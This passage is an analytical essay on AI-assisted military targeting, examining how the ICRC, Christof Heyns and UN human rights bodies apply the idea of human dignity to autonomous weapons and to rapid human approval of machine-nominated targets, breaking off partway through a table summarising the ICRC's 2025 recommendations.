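# Human dignity and AI-assisted targeting: the positions of the Red Cross and UN human rights bodies

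## AI targeting aids, human approval and the bodies that comment on them

AI-assisted targeting is the use of machine-learning software to help armed forces decide whom or what to attack. The software analyses drone video, satellite images, phone records and other data and proposes targets, which a human approves or rejects, sometimes within seconds. Its critics include the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, and United Nations human rights experts and bodies. They first objected to weapons that attack without any human decision, partly on grounds of human dignity. On this view, some ways of deciding to kill wrong the person killed even if the attack is otherwise lawful. The critics have since extended some of their concern to systems in which a human still decides. It is unclear how far their demands would change,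 or even slow, a routine of quick approvals.

Until recently, states negotiating over military AI discussed only autonomous weapons (Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, 2025). Some armies had already been using targeting software for years when the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, the first UN resolution on military AI as a whole, in December 2024.

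### From sensor data to strike

An AI decision-support system (AI-DSS) is software that processes data to give people analyses, predictions or recommendations. In targeting, these concern whom or what to attack. Armies have had simpler decision aids for decades. A conventional program can calculate an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, and it always gives the same answer for the same figures. The newer systems learn statistical patterns from large datasets, and their users often cannot trace how an input led to an output. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) distinguishes systems that organise and describe data, systems that predict, and systems that recommend a course of action. A single product may do all three.

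In a hypothetical case, a man lives in a city where an army is fighting an armed group. Nobody is looking for him yet, but the army is collecting satellite images, drone footage, intercepted calls, phone locations and social media posts from the whole city.

Software then identifies possible targets by matching or scoring. Matching works well for objects. A program compares shapes in an image with examples of, say, rocket launchers, and marks the likely ones. In April 2017 the US Defense Department set up Project Maven to do this kind of work on drone video, which analysts had until then watched by eye. By 2019 US drones in the Middle East had gathered more than 4 million hours of video. Scoring is better suited to people, because a picture seldom shows what part someone plays in a war. Nadibaidze and colleagues describe Skynet, a US National Security Agency program that reportedly searched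 records from Pakistan's mobile phone network for habits of travel and contact typical of couriers for terrorist groups, and gave each person a score. The scores informed drone strikes, though probably alongside other intelligence. Journalists have reported that Lavender, an Israeli army system, scored people in Gaza in a similar way.

Scores become a target list only once officers set a cut-off, which they do long before anyone looks at the individuals on the list. Even a small error rate can fill the list with the wrong people. Suppose a city has a million residents, 1,000 of them fighters. A program that flags 90 per cent of the fighters and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of everyone else will list 900 fighters and 999 other people. A higher cut-off would remove many of the wrong names but also some of the right ones.

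When a man's score passes the cut-off, his name joins a queue as a machine-nominated target, meaning a person or object that software proposes for attack and a human then approves or rejects. Other tools may add his home address, a suitable weapon and an estimate of how many civilians the blast would kill. In its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the ICRC says that some states have already computerised the casualty estimate, and warns that where several systems feed one decision, an error in one can spread through the whole plan. If the phone used to calculate the man's score now belongs to his brother, every later step concerns the wrong person.

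A human analyst can then check the nomination by comparing it with other intelligence, looking at recent footage and asking what explains the score. Someone with the authority, often a commander with a legal adviser at hand, then approves or rejects the target. If it is approved, a crew carries out the strike. Most of the targeting work happens before approval. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite an estimate by the targeting scholar Merel Ekelhof that intelligence staff do 85 to 90 per cent of it. The approver judges a file that other people and programs have put together, and may have little other information.

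Armies want these systems largely for their speed. An AI-DSS can turn data from many sources into a targeting recommendation within seconds, as the ICRC notes in *We cannot let AI be deployed on battlefield without oversight and regulation*. Analysts' checks do not speed up at the same rate. When targets are nominated faster than analysts can check them, an army can add staff, let the queue grow or spend less time on each target. If it cuts that time far enough, the result is rapid approval, in which machine-nominated targets are approved so quickly, or in such numbers, that little independent checking is possible. Haste also increases automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output even when other available information calls it into question.

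### Decision support and autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that, once a person activates it, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. The system compares what its sensors detect with a "target profile", such as the shape, speed or radar signature of a military vehicle. The ICRC gives the example of anti-missile defences already in service on warships. Air defences of this sort generally run on simple rules and contain no AI, so not every autonomous weapon uses AI. An army can also use AI to choose targets without having an autonomous weapon.

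On the ICRC's account, an AI decision support system (AI-DSS) can feed information to a weapon without the result being an autonomous weapon system (AWS), as long as a human decides whether to use force after the software nominates a target. The same image-recognition program, with the same training data and the same errors, can therefore be used in either kind of system. It is decision support when it draws a box round a truck on a screen and an officer decides whether to fire, but if engineers connect its output directly to a missile launcher, the combination is an autonomous weapon.

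The ICRC wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people, but it accepts decision support under conditions. Yet the definition that separates the two sets no minimum for what the human must do. An officer who glances at a file and presses a button is formally a decision-maker, just like one who studies it for an hour. Nadibaidze and colleagues warn that having a human "in the loop" guarantees no particular quality of involvement. The ICRC uses the term "human rubber stamp" for someone who launches an attack solely on the system's output, without weighing the other information reasonably available.

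### The law an approver must apply

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, has no rule written specifically for AI. Its main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions (official text in the ICRC's *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, 2010). The United States and Israel have not joined the Protocol, but the core of these rules binds them as customary law, which develops from the general practice of states.

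The principle of distinction, set out in Article 48 of Additional Protocol I, requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants and direct their operations only against military objectives. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Under Article 50, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. The Protocol does not express doubt as a percentage, so its text does not settle whether a score of 80 out of 100 from a targeting aid removes the doubt about a person's status or shows that doubt remains.

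Under the proportionality rule in Article 51, an attack on a lawful target is still prohibited if it may be expected to cause civilian harm "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". A program can estimate the number of deaths, but whether that number is excessive depends on what the commander hopes to gain and how one weighs that gain against the lives, which can't be measured in the same unit.

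**Precautions in attack.** Article 57 requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful, and to choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. They must call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. They must also give civilians effective advance warning, unless circumstances do not permit it.

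Article 57's duty to verify bears most directly on rapid approval, but it sets no minimum time and depends on what is "feasible". In its online casebook, the ICRC acknowledges that lawyers dispute which precautions are feasible, and it lists the importance and urgency of destroying a target among the considerations that may count. An army has very little time to check a target when an enemy rocket crew is about to fire. The man in the invented case sleeps at the same address every night, so an army would need another reason to approve his death in seconds.

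Lawyers also disagree about who must verify targets. The ICRC holds that IHL allows machines to carry out technical tasks but requires humans to judge whether an attack is lawful and to answer for that judgment. Some law-of-war specialists argue that Article 57 does not require human judgment in targeting, and states hold widely different views.

International human rights law (IHRL) adds a right that belongs to the individual. Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966) provides that "No one shall be arbitrarily deprived of his life." The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, interprets that article in its *General comment No. 36*. It describes life as the supreme right, which states may not suspend even in armed conflict. In paragraph 64, the subject of Todeschini's *The Human Rights Committee's General Comment No. 36* (2019), the Committee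 accepts that lethal force in armed conflict is in general not arbitrary if it is consistent with IHL. Whether a killing in war violates the right to life therefore depends mostly on the IHL rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions. Outside armed conflict the test is far stricter, and state agents may kill only where strictly necessary to protect life from an imminent threat. A list of names for later attack could hardly meet that standard.

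### Dignity as a legal term

The word "dignity" appears in none of these targeting rules. Lawyers who want to bring it to bear have to draw on other texts.

The UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948. Its preamble affirms the "inherent dignity" of all members of the human family as a foundation of freedom, justice and peace. This makes dignity a basis for rights in general, but the Declaration is not a treaty and contains no guidance on how an officer should handle a target nomination.

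Common Article 3 of the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 is more concrete. It bans "outrages upon personal dignity, in particular humiliating and degrading treatment". The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, in *International Humanitarian Law*, counts this ban as customary law. But the article protects people who take no active part in hostilities, including fighters who have laid down their arms or are out of action because of wounds or detention. Droege, in *In truth the leitmotiv*, treats outrages upon dignity as a form of ill-treatment, alongside torture and cruel treatment. A fighter on a target list is still taking part in hostilities, and the army is attacking him rather than detaining him. Anyone who bases an objection to machine nomination on this clause therefore has to argue for the connection.

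The Martens clause is named after the Russian diplomat who proposed it in 1899. Its modern version, in Article 1 of Additional Protocol I, keeps civilians and combatants under the protection of custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" in cases that no treaty covers. Because it mentions combatants, the clause appeals to people who think that the way an enemy decides to kill a soldier can wrong him too. However, dignity has to be read into "humanity", and lawyers dispute whether the clause can prohibit anything by itself or only guides the reading of other rules.

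A disagreement about the idea of dignity underlies these textual problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dignity* notes that the word has no single incontestable meaning; it has stood for composure, integrity and social rank as well as for the unearned worth that all humans share equally. Human rights lawyers mean the last of these, but that does not settle what dignity requires. McCrudden (2008), in *Human Dignity and Judicial Interpretation of Human Rights*, argued that beyond a basic minimum core there is little common understanding, within or across jurisdictions, of what dignity demands, and that judges can adapt the term to local purposes. His critics reply that the shared core is more substantial than he allows. The disagreement matters in targeting because two people can agree that the man in the city has the same worth as anyone else and still disagree about whether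 respect for that worth requires a human being to study his case or only requires the strike to be lawful and accurate.

### Who speaks, and with what authority

The ICRC, founded in 1863, describes its mission as protecting the "lives and dignity" of victims of armed conflict. States have given it a mandate to do so through the Geneva Conventions and other instruments. It has also played a large part in developing the rules on weapons and methods of war. Military lawyers therefore take its interpretations of IHL seriously, although it cannot make law.

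The UN Human Rights Council is a political body of 47 states elected by the General Assembly, and its resolutions are recommendations. The Council creates the posts of the special rapporteurs, independent experts who each cover a country or a theme such as torture. There were 46 thematic and 14 country mandates as of June 2025, according to *A Practical Guide to the UN Special Procedures* (2025) by ISHR, a Geneva human rights organisation. The experts are unpaid and are not UN staff, which is meant to underline their independence. It also means that a rapporteur's report commits neither the UN nor any government. Such reports can still shape later law. Dominguez Redondo notes that the drafters of new human rights standards have regularly drawn on these experts. The Council also has an Advisory Committee of 18 experts, who write studies at its request.

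The Human Rights Committee is separate from the Council. Its 18 independent members monitor compliance with the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and are elected by the states that have joined it. The Committee's general comments interpret the Covenant, which binds those states, but the comments themselves are not binding. The International Court of Justice said in its 2010 *Diallo* judgment that it should give the Committee's interpretation "great weight". The Court has not given the same endorsement to the views of a rapporteur or to an Advisory Committee study.

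The UN human rights office (OHCHR) is the staff of the High Commissioner for Human Rights, the UN's top human rights official. ISHR's *Handbook on Engaging with the UN Special Procedures* (2021) places the office within the UN Secretariat, where it supports the other human rights bodies. It also publishes its own reports, which do not bind states.

None of these bodies can create a duty for an army by publishing a text about AI targeting, but a text may describe a duty the army already has. When the ICRC writes that users of an AI-DSS must assess information from all sources reasonably available, it is applying what it takes to be existing law. If it reads Article 57 correctly, the obligation holds whether or not the ICRC restates it. The ICRC also advises armed forces to slow down at certain points to leave time for deliberation. An army that ignores this advice breaks the law only if its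 haste also leads it to skip a feasible check.

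## The dignity objection to autonomous weapons

According to the dignity objection, even a lawful killing can wrong its victim. Christof Heyns, then UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, presented the argument to the Human Rights Council in 2013. The ICRC later relied on a version of it when asking states to ban autonomous weapons that target people. Only some parts of the argument depend on the absence of a human decision, so it is unclear how much of it applies when an officer approves each target.

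### Heyns's reports to the UN

*Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (Heyns, 2013) called on states to suspend the testing, production, transfer and use of "lethal autonomous robotics", Heyns's term for autonomous weapons, until they had agreed on an international framework. Heyns took the case for these weapons seriously, noting that robots do not act out of fear or revenge. A soldier who cannot tell whether a stranger is a fighter may shoot to save himself, while a robot can move closer and hold its fire until someone shoots at it.

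Heyns then wrote that even if robots could obey IHL and would save lives on average, it might be inherently wrong to let them decide whom to kill. If so, no level of technical competence could justify using them. His concern covered enemy fighters as well as civilians. The targeting rules give little protection to a fighter whom the enemy may lawfully shoot, but Heyns thought such a fighter might still be wronged by the way he is killed.

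Heyns noted that most legal and moral codes assume that humans make the decisions that have grave consequences for other people. Sports officials let machines judge whether a ball was out, but courts do not let them decide cases, and legal systems are reluctant to try absent defendants. Heyns also drew on the philosopher Peter Asaro, who argued that IHL implicitly requires a human decision before anyone uses lethal force. If Asaro is right, every death without such a decision is an arbitrary deprivation of life, which human rights law forbids. Heyns added that a human has to make the decision and take moral responsibility for each life lost, which robots cannot do because they "lack morality and mortality".

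This part of the report does not use the word "dignity". Heyns came closest when he cited the philosopher Robert Sparrow's comparison of robot warfare to the extermination of vermin and wrote of a "mechanized pesticide".

Heyns also discussed weapons that a human supervises and can override. He warned that the supervisor may be unable to use this power in practice, because a robot can reach its decisions in nanoseconds and the supervisor may have no practical access to the information behind them. He classed such weapons as autonomous in effect. The comparison with machine-nominated targets is imperfect, because a supervised weapon fires unless someone stops it, whereas a nominated target is not struck until someone approves. An officer who runs out of time can therefore withhold approval. But an officer who sees a score and cannot find out what produced it has hardly better access to the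 relevant information than the supervisor Heyns described.

Heyns raised dignity by name a year later, in a part of his 2014 report to the UN General Assembly on less lethal and unmanned weapons in law enforcement. He described products such as the Skunk, a South African riot-control drone, and argued that police have a much stronger duty than soldiers to consider each individual's circumstances before using force. Many people, he wrote, would see force from unmanned systems as an affront to human dignity, for example when used against striking mine workers. Because "unmanned" here includes machines that a police officer steers from a distance, Heyns accepted, at least for policing, that force can offend dignity even when a human makes every decision.

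In a separate part of the report, on statistics about the right to life, Heyns argued that protecting life involves more than counting deaths. Someone who considers only the totals will favour whatever saves the most people, but Heyns thought human rights law does not allow lives to be weighed against one another in this way. He wrote that the law's purpose is to protect "dignified life".

### The right to a dignified life

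Heyns made the fullest version of the argument after he had left the UN post. *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (Heyns, 2017) distinguishes whether machines can target properly from whether they should. Heyns expected machines to improve and conceded that human compliance with IHL is "appallingly low", but he still answered no to the second question, citing both the right to life and the right to dignity.

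On the right to life, Heyns developed Asaro's claim about arbitrary killing. He argued that someone must take the time to consider whether force is really necessary in the particular case, and then approve it. A person who programs or activates an autonomous weapon cannot do this, because that person decides in advance, based on imagined situations. Heyns compared this to a mandatory death penalty, which human rights bodies widely regard as a violation of the right to life because the legislature has settled the sentence for everyone who meets certain criteria and left the judge nothing to decide. He also cited a 2006 ruling by Germany's Constitutional Court, which struck down a law that would have let the defence minister order a hijacked airliner shot down. In his view, the law was wrong partly because parliament had ruled on a hypothetical case and decided beforehand that a category of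 people might be killed.

Both comparisons are relevant to the cut-off scores that officers set for a target list. An officer who puts everyone above a certain score on the list has also ruled in advance on people he does not yet know about. But putting someone on the list is not yet an order to kill him, and an approver can still consider each person individually, which a judge cannot do under a mandatory sentence.

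Heyns started from the idea that each person deserves to be treated as a separate and irreplaceable individual. He argued that an army that leaves the decision to kill to an algorithm reduces its targets to the zeros and ones of digital code and makes one death indistinguishable from another. The victim also has no chance of appealing to the humanity of the enemy. Heyns admitted that this chance is often slight in modern warfare, but he thought it mattered that nobody had yet ruled it out entirely.

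Heyns illustrated the point with Franz Stigler, a German fighter pilot who came upon a crippled American bomber in December 1943. Stigler could have earned a medal by shooting it down, but he escorted it to safety. In Heyns's view, a killing in war has had to be both lawful and, in the judgment of a human being, warranted. An autonomous weapon removes that human judgment, so some people will die whom a soldier would have spared.

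Heyns drew on African human rights law to link the right to life with the right to dignity. The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights expressly recognises a right to respect for dignity, while the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights mentions dignity only in passing. The African Commission, which monitors the Charter, interprets the right to life as protecting a "dignified life". Heyns argued that someone who loses the protection of the right to life by fighting keeps the right to dignity.

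He did not object to computers as such, and wrote that judges may use them to inform their decisions as long as the judges make the value judgments. For weapons, he adopted the test of meaningful human control, which requires humans to control the use of force in substance and not only in form. The test has no agreed legal definition, and his version was fairly permissive. He could imagine that a human who programmed the weapon and had a chance to override it would have enough control, provided that the power to override was real. It would not be real if everything went so fast "that there is no room for human decision-making". He concluded that where human control is meaningful, the dignity problem does not arise and armies may even have a duty to use a system that targets better than people do.

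By that standard, an officer who properly examines a nomination before approving it does not wrong the target in this way, even if the software found him. Rapid approval may fail Heyns's condition about speed, but he did not specify how much time a human decision needs.

### The Human Rights Committee's condition

In paragraph 65 of its General comment No. 36 (2018), the Human Rights Committee wrote that autonomous weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgement" raise difficult legal and ethical questions about the right to life, including who is legally responsible for their use. The Committee said that states should not develop or operate such weapons, in war or peace, without first establishing that their use conforms with the right to life and other international law.

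The Committee's position is weaker than the one Heyns wanted. He held that killing without human deliberation violates the right to life in itself, however well the weapon performs, whereas the Committee left states room to show that a weapon complies. The Committee also did not explain what compassion adds to judgment. IHL requires a commander to judge whether civilian harm would be excessive, but not to feel compassion for a lawful target, so a weapon could fail to meet the Committee's description without breaking any targeting rule.

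The description does not fit an army in which officers approve each target, because officers have compassion and judgment whether or not they use them. But paragraph 65 also imposes a broader duty on states to always consider the effect on the right to life when they acquire or use weapons, and when they develop or adopt "means or methods of warfare". A state could hardly deny that a system for finding people to attack is a method of warfare. On that reading, before adopting the system it would have to consider how quickly its officers will be approving names, though the paragraph does not specify what it should conclude.

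### How the ICRC came to propose a ban

The ICRC discussed the issue with independent experts at a two-day meeting in Geneva in August 2017. The resulting ICRC paper, *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018), treats three concerns as central: human agency in decisions to use force, moral responsibility for those decisions, and the dignity of the people attacked. Earlier campaigns against weapons such as poison gas, landmines and blinding lasers had dealt with what the weapons did to their victims. Here the ICRC was also concerned with the process. Its central claim about dignity was that it matters how a person is killed or injured as well as whether it happens.

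The ICRC argued that human agency is lost because the user of an autonomous weapon does not know which specific target it will hit, where or when. A soldier with an ordinary weapon fires at a specific armoured vehicle on a specific street corner at that moment, whereas one who activates an autonomous weapon gives it a technical description of the target, an area measured in square kilometres and a period of minutes or hours. The ICRC saw landmines, which work in a similar way, as a primitive form of handing over the decision to kill.

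It tied moral responsibility to the giving of reasons. If a weapon kills a group of soldiers, engineers may be able to explain that it attacked them because they matched the target profile. That would not explain why it was right to attack them in those circumstances. A human attacker can be asked to justify the attack, and can also decide not to attack someone who fits the profile.

In one passage the ICRC also discussed "decision aids". It wrote that software that only advises can raise ethical concerns too, especially if nobody checks the output against other sources before a human authorises the attack, because over-reliance on an algorithm would "diminish the meaning of the consequent human decision". It considered the problem particularly serious when the software starts the attack itself. The ICRC had therefore connected the ethical argument to machine-nominated targets by 2018, several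 years before it issued its sixteen recommendations on decision support. However, the passage concerns the meaning of the decision and does not mention the target's dignity.

The ICRC also looked at opinion polls, since the Martens clause refers to the public conscience. In a 2011 survey, 81 per cent of respondents rejected autonomous weapons and 53 per cent rejected remote-controlled drones, which suggests that human control reduces people's objections but does not remove them. A 2017 poll of 11,500 people in 25 countries found 56 per cent against autonomous weapons and 24 per cent in favour. The ICRC warned that public opinion is not the same as public conscience.

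In 2018 the ICRC said only that these concerns would "perhaps" rule out anti-personnel AWS, meaning autonomous weapons designed or used to target human beings directly. In May 2021 it took a firmer position, recommending that states adopt binding rules to prohibit autonomous weapons that apply force against persons and those with unpredictable effects, and to restrict the rest (ICRC, 2021). It based the proposed ban on anti-personnel weapons on "ethical considerations to safeguard humanity" as well as on the protection of civilians and of fighters who are out of action. As far as it knew, no army was using such weapons, apart from landmines.

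The ICRC proposed classing a weapon as autonomous if no person chooses the specific target. It applied this test to armed "sentry guns" at certain borders and military bases. These guns could already select human targets, but their users still had to authorise each use of force by remote control, so the guns fell outside the proposed ban. The guns are a small-scale example of machines nominating targets. The ICRC said that a software upgrade, or just a change of doctrine, would be enough to make many remote-controlled systems autonomous. It did not address whether a guard who authorises whatever the gun selects has really chosen the target.

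The ICRC has continued to support the ban since then. In October 2025 it published a position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, to help states apply existing law and to contribute to the talks on new rules. In 2026, in answers to common questions about military AI, the ICRC summarised the dignity argument. It said that the process by which an anti-personnel autonomous weapon works would "reduce humans to data points", and that this undermines the principle that people should never be reduced to objects. It added that only humans can recognise the intrinsic value of human life.

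The ICRC also had practical reasons for a ban. A person's status can change in a moment, and signs of surrender or injury depend heavily on context, which machines interpret poorly. It also pointed to landmines, which armies could in theory use lawfully but overwhelmingly have not. Better technology would weaken these practical reasons somewhat, but not the argument about data points.

In the same answers, the ICRC raised concerns about decision-support software, including unreliable outputs, automation bias and users who rubber-stamp the results. It did not repeat the objection that people become data points.

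### Which premises need the human to be absent

Heyns and the ICRC combined three objections: no human deliberates on the particular death, the attacker treats the person as data, and nobody capable of moral responsibility makes the decision. When a weapon selects a target and fires by itself, all three tend to be true, and there is little reason to separate them. But some can be true without the others when an officer approves a target that software has nominated.

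The complaint about deliberation can still hold when an officer approves the target, because the officer may do so without weighing the reasons for and against. In the case of the man in the city whose phone now belongs to his brother, a human has deliberated on the death if the officer reads the intelligence, asks who is carrying the phone and considers leaving the target alone. If the officer only sees a name and a score and presses a button, the last person to weigh anything was whoever set the cut-off, who knew nothing about either brother.

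The dignity objection also depends on how much deliberation a killing in war requires. A gunner who shells a trench does not consider each soldier in it, and IHL lets commanders attack enemy fighters because of their status, without first identifying them as individuals. Heyns accepted this and asked for human deliberation somewhere in the process, not at every shot. A defender of rapid approval could reply that officers deliberated when they designed the system and set its thresholds. Heyns's comparison with the mandatory death penalty counts against that reply, but his willingness to accept original programming plus an override seems to support it. The two positions are consistent if the override lets someone consider the individual case, which requires that the approver have enough time to find a reason to refuse.

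The objection that autonomous weapons reduce people to data depends less than the other dignity objections on the absence of a human. Software calculates a person's score before any officer sees the name, and the calculation is the same whether the result goes to a missile or to a screen. If the calculation itself wrongs the person, then software that only nominates targets has already wronged them, and careful human review afterwards cannot undo it. By that reasoning, the cards and lists that intelligence officers kept on people long before such software existed would also violate dignity, but few people would say that every such file does.

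A narrower version of the objection is more plausible. It holds that an attacker treats someone as mere data when nothing about him except the data can affect whether he dies. Under this version, an officer removes the problem by looking beyond the score, but not if the score is all he has. Heyns evidently held something like this view, since he wrote that meaningful human control prevents the reduction of people to objects. It is less clear whether the ICRC's 2026 wording fits this version. The ICRC attributes the problem to the "process" by which an autonomous weapon functions, but much of that process, in which software matches sensor readings to a profile, can also take place inside a decision aid. If the ICRC thinks that a human decision makes the difference, the quality of that decision has to matter for dignity as well as accuracy.

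Taken literally, the objection about responsibility applies only when no human makes the decision. An officer is a moral agent. He can feel remorse, and others can blame or prosecute him. If he approves a strike, however quickly, someone capable of responsibility has made the decision.

A weaker complaint remains. In 2018 the ICRC described the "moral buffer", the tendency of operators to shift responsibility onto a machine they regard as a legitimate authority. Its point about reasons also applies. If the man's family asked why he had to die, an officer who knew only the man's score could report what caused the strike but could not justify it, even though he would be answerable for it. That is a serious failing, but it is a failing of someone who was present, and the remedy is for him to find out more before he approves. The complaint therefore leads back to the demand for deliberation.

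If a human approves a strike in any way, the objection about responsibility no longer holds in its literal form. The objections about deliberation and data can still apply if the approval is perfunctory enough, but they do not give armies a standard for judging when it is.

### Criticism and replies

Philosophers and lawyers have criticized the argument since it first appeared. Sharkey (2018), who critically examines the link between dignity and autonomous weapons, lists the philosopher Dieter Birnbacher among those who object to relying on dignity. One of the main criticisms is that the word is too vague to support a ban, because a term that can be used to condemn almost anything gives lawmakers little guidance. McCrudden's finding that courts share only a minimal core of meaning strengthens this criticism.

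Defenders of the dignity objection often reply that law already uses vague terms. In *Dignity, Ubuntu, Humanity and autonomous weapon systems (AWS) debate*, Chengeta responds to the charge that the related notion of humanity is too vague or poorly defined to use. He connects it with *ubuntu*, a southern African idea that a person is a person through others, and points to humanity's influence on human rights, humanitarian and criminal law. Commanders also have to apply the word "excessive" in the proportionality rule, and nobody proposes to delete the rule because they disagree about borderline cases. This reply works well for clear cases, which arguably include an autonomous weapon that hunts people, because no human considers the victim at all. The vagueness of dignity is a real handicap in borderline cases, such as when an officer spends a short time on each file.

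Other critics point to the lives that better targeting could save. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has defended autonomous weapons, under certain circumstances, because they might protect civilians better than soldiers do. If he is right, banning them for the sake of dignity would lead to more deaths. Heyns answered that human rights law already accepts such losses, since it forbids torture even where it might save people and limits mass surveillance even where it might prevent an attack. He also denied that the choice was simply between civilians' lives and fighters' dignity, because autonomous weapons would still make errors and there might be nobody to hold accountable for them.

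Others see this independence from results as the argument's main advantage. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons: Put Human Dignity First* argues that campaigners should not rely mainly on the principle of distinction, because engineers may one day build weapons that can tell soldiers from civilians. Human Rights Watch argued in a 2025 report, quoted by the news site Common Dreams, that the dignity concerns would remain even if the weapons made no errors. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany (2025) argues against autonomous weapons even if they follow the rules of hostilities better than people do, and bases his argument on the importance of a human capacity to act. He was a member of the Human Rights Committee when it adopted General comment No. 36.

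The analogy with torture is questionable, however. A torturer sets out to break a helpless person, whereas the army may lawfully kill the fighter in Heyns's example by other means. The civilians who would die in a less accurate attack have dignity too. A supporter of the ban has to explain why respect for the fighter requires a method that kills more civilians, and appealing to a "dignified life" identifies the value at stake but does not explain this. Anyone who used dignity to demand slower approvals would face the same difficulty if the delay let an enemy rocket crew fire, but not if the delay did no harm, as with a man who sleeps at the same address every night.

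The most damaging criticism compares autonomous weapons with ordinary ones. Someone bombed from a high-flying aircraft cannot plead with the crew, who may know nothing about him, and an artillery shell kills people regardless of their individual merit. Birnbacher argued that the victims of autonomous weapons suffer no greater disrespect than these people do. Critics therefore see no reason why, if ordinary bombing is compatible with dignity, an autonomous weapon with the same effects is not.

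Heyns's answer was partly that people who know a machine may one day select them as targets live in a bleaker world, even if those killed cannot tell the difference. This argument depends on what people know and fear, and they also fear bombers. The ICRC can give a firmer answer because, in its view, the important thing is that a person chooses the specific target. A bomber crew, or the officers who sent it, chose a particular building and time and can explain why, whereas the user of an autonomous weapon did not make that choice and cannot explain it.

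That answer preserves the objection to autonomous weapons but makes it harder to extend to AI-assisted targeting. If a human choice of target is enough to make bombing respectful, then human approval of a target nominated by software seems respectful too, unless the approval was so cursory that nobody can be said to have chosen. To extend the objection, someone could argue that anonymous bombing also offends against dignity, as Heyns came close to doing with remote-controlled force against strikers. But that argument would also condemn much of modern warfare. Sharkey accepts part of this, concluding that autonomous weapons can offend against dignity in several ways but are not unique in doing so. She advises their opponents not to rely on dignity alone.

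## The ICRC's recommendations on AI decision support

The ICRC used the dignity argument much less for software that advises a human than it had for autonomous weapons. In April 2025 it sent the UN Secretary-General sixteen recommendations on AI decision-support systems, as an annex to its answer to General Assembly resolution 79/239. It mentions dignity in the first recommendation. The other fifteen cover practical matters such as datasets, screens, training and legal review, and the ICRC does not ask states in any of them to stop attacking people whom software has proposed as targets.

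### From weapons to decision support, 2019 to 2024

Decision support was a side topic in the ICRC's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict*, a 2019 position paper that the organisation updated in 2021. The ICRC noted that the same type of software might control a weapon or support a human's decision about a target, but it thought autonomy in weapons raised the most urgent questions. The paper also introduced a "human-centred approach" to military AI. The ICRC now explains this as paying attention to the people whom military AI may affect and to the duties of those who use it or order its use.

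In October 2023, two ICRC advisers, one military and one legal, addressed decision support directly in *Algorithms of war* (Stewart and Hinds, 2023), noting that autonomous weapons had tended to dominate the debate. They examined two advantages that supporters claim for AI in military decisions, less harm to civilians and a faster tempo, and considered what each would mean for civilians. In its 2025 recommendations, the ICRC encourages the use of AI to reduce harm to civilians but is wary of a faster tempo.

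In the footnotes to its 2025 submission, the ICRC draws on its 2024 publications. It had held an expert consultation with the Geneva Academy, a centre for the study of IHL and human rights law, and it cites the resulting report for the point that automation bias is particularly strong under stress and pressure. It cites an expert report, *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, for the principle that humans must keep control of decisions that threaten life and dignity. In its own 2024 report on the challenges facing IHL, the ICRC had already warned that faster operations increase the risk of miscalculation and escalation, and that a user might approve whatever the software proposes.

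*Artificial intelligence in military decision-making*, an August 2024 post on the ICRC's legal blog, comes closest to the argument against autonomous weapons. In it, Wen Zhou and Anna Rosalie Greipl wrote that "the process by which these AI DSS function" challenges people's ability to exercise judgment, and they were especially concerned about decisions that affect people's lives, dignity and communities. The ICRC (2021) had used almost the same phrase about autonomous weapons. The complaint about decision support is milder, because an autonomous weapon takes the choice of target away from a human, while Zhou and Greipl feared that software would erode a judgment someone still exercises.

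### The guiding principle

The ICRC's first recommendation, which it calls a guiding principle, is that states and warring parties must preserve human control and judgment in "decisions that pose risks to the life, liberty, and dignity" of people caught up in a conflict. AI-DSS must remain tools that support human decision-making and must not "impair or displace" it. The ICRC considers this essential both for obeying the law and for upholding ethical standards. It presumably includes liberty because the recommendations also cover detention. Its statement of the same principle for military AI in general mentions only life and dignity.

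Dignity has a different role here than in the case against autonomous weapons, where the ICRC argues that the way the weapon arrives at an attack offends against dignity, even if it hits the right person. In the guiding principle, dignity is one of three things that a decision may put at risk, and human judgment helps to protect it. A reader can agree with that without believing that a lawful and accurate strike could wrong its target. The reference to ethical standards leaves room for that stronger view, but the ICRC does not develop it, and the word "dignity" does not appear again in the sixteen recommendations.

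"Impair" sets the stricter standard of the two verbs. If the ICRC had ruled out only software that displaces human decisions, an army could comply by having an officer press the button. But an officer who formally makes the decision may still have too little explanation, or too much material, to judge the case. Most of the later recommendations are meant to prevent this.

### How strong the wording is

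The ICRC describes the recommendations as preliminary and non-exhaustive. They differ in their verbs and in whom they address. The ICRC directs some at "developers", who design and program the systems, and others at "users", including the commanders who order the systems' use.

| No. | Subject | Addressed to | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human control and judgment | States and parties to conflicts | must |
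| 2 | Interfaces | Developers | should |
| 3 | Datasets | Developers and users | should |
| 4 | Bias | Developers and users | should |
| 5 | Testing | Developers | should |
| 6 | Re-testing | Developers | should |
| 7 | Legal review | States | must for systems involved in the use of weapons; should consider for other decisions on force or detention |
| 8 | Protecting civilians | States and developers | should consider |
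| 9 | Restricting uses | Users and armed forces | should; must never for nuclear command and control |
| 10 | Autonomous anti-personnel targeting | Nobody in particular | must not |
| 11 | Doctrine and procedures | States | need to; should |
| 12 | Training | Armed forces | should |
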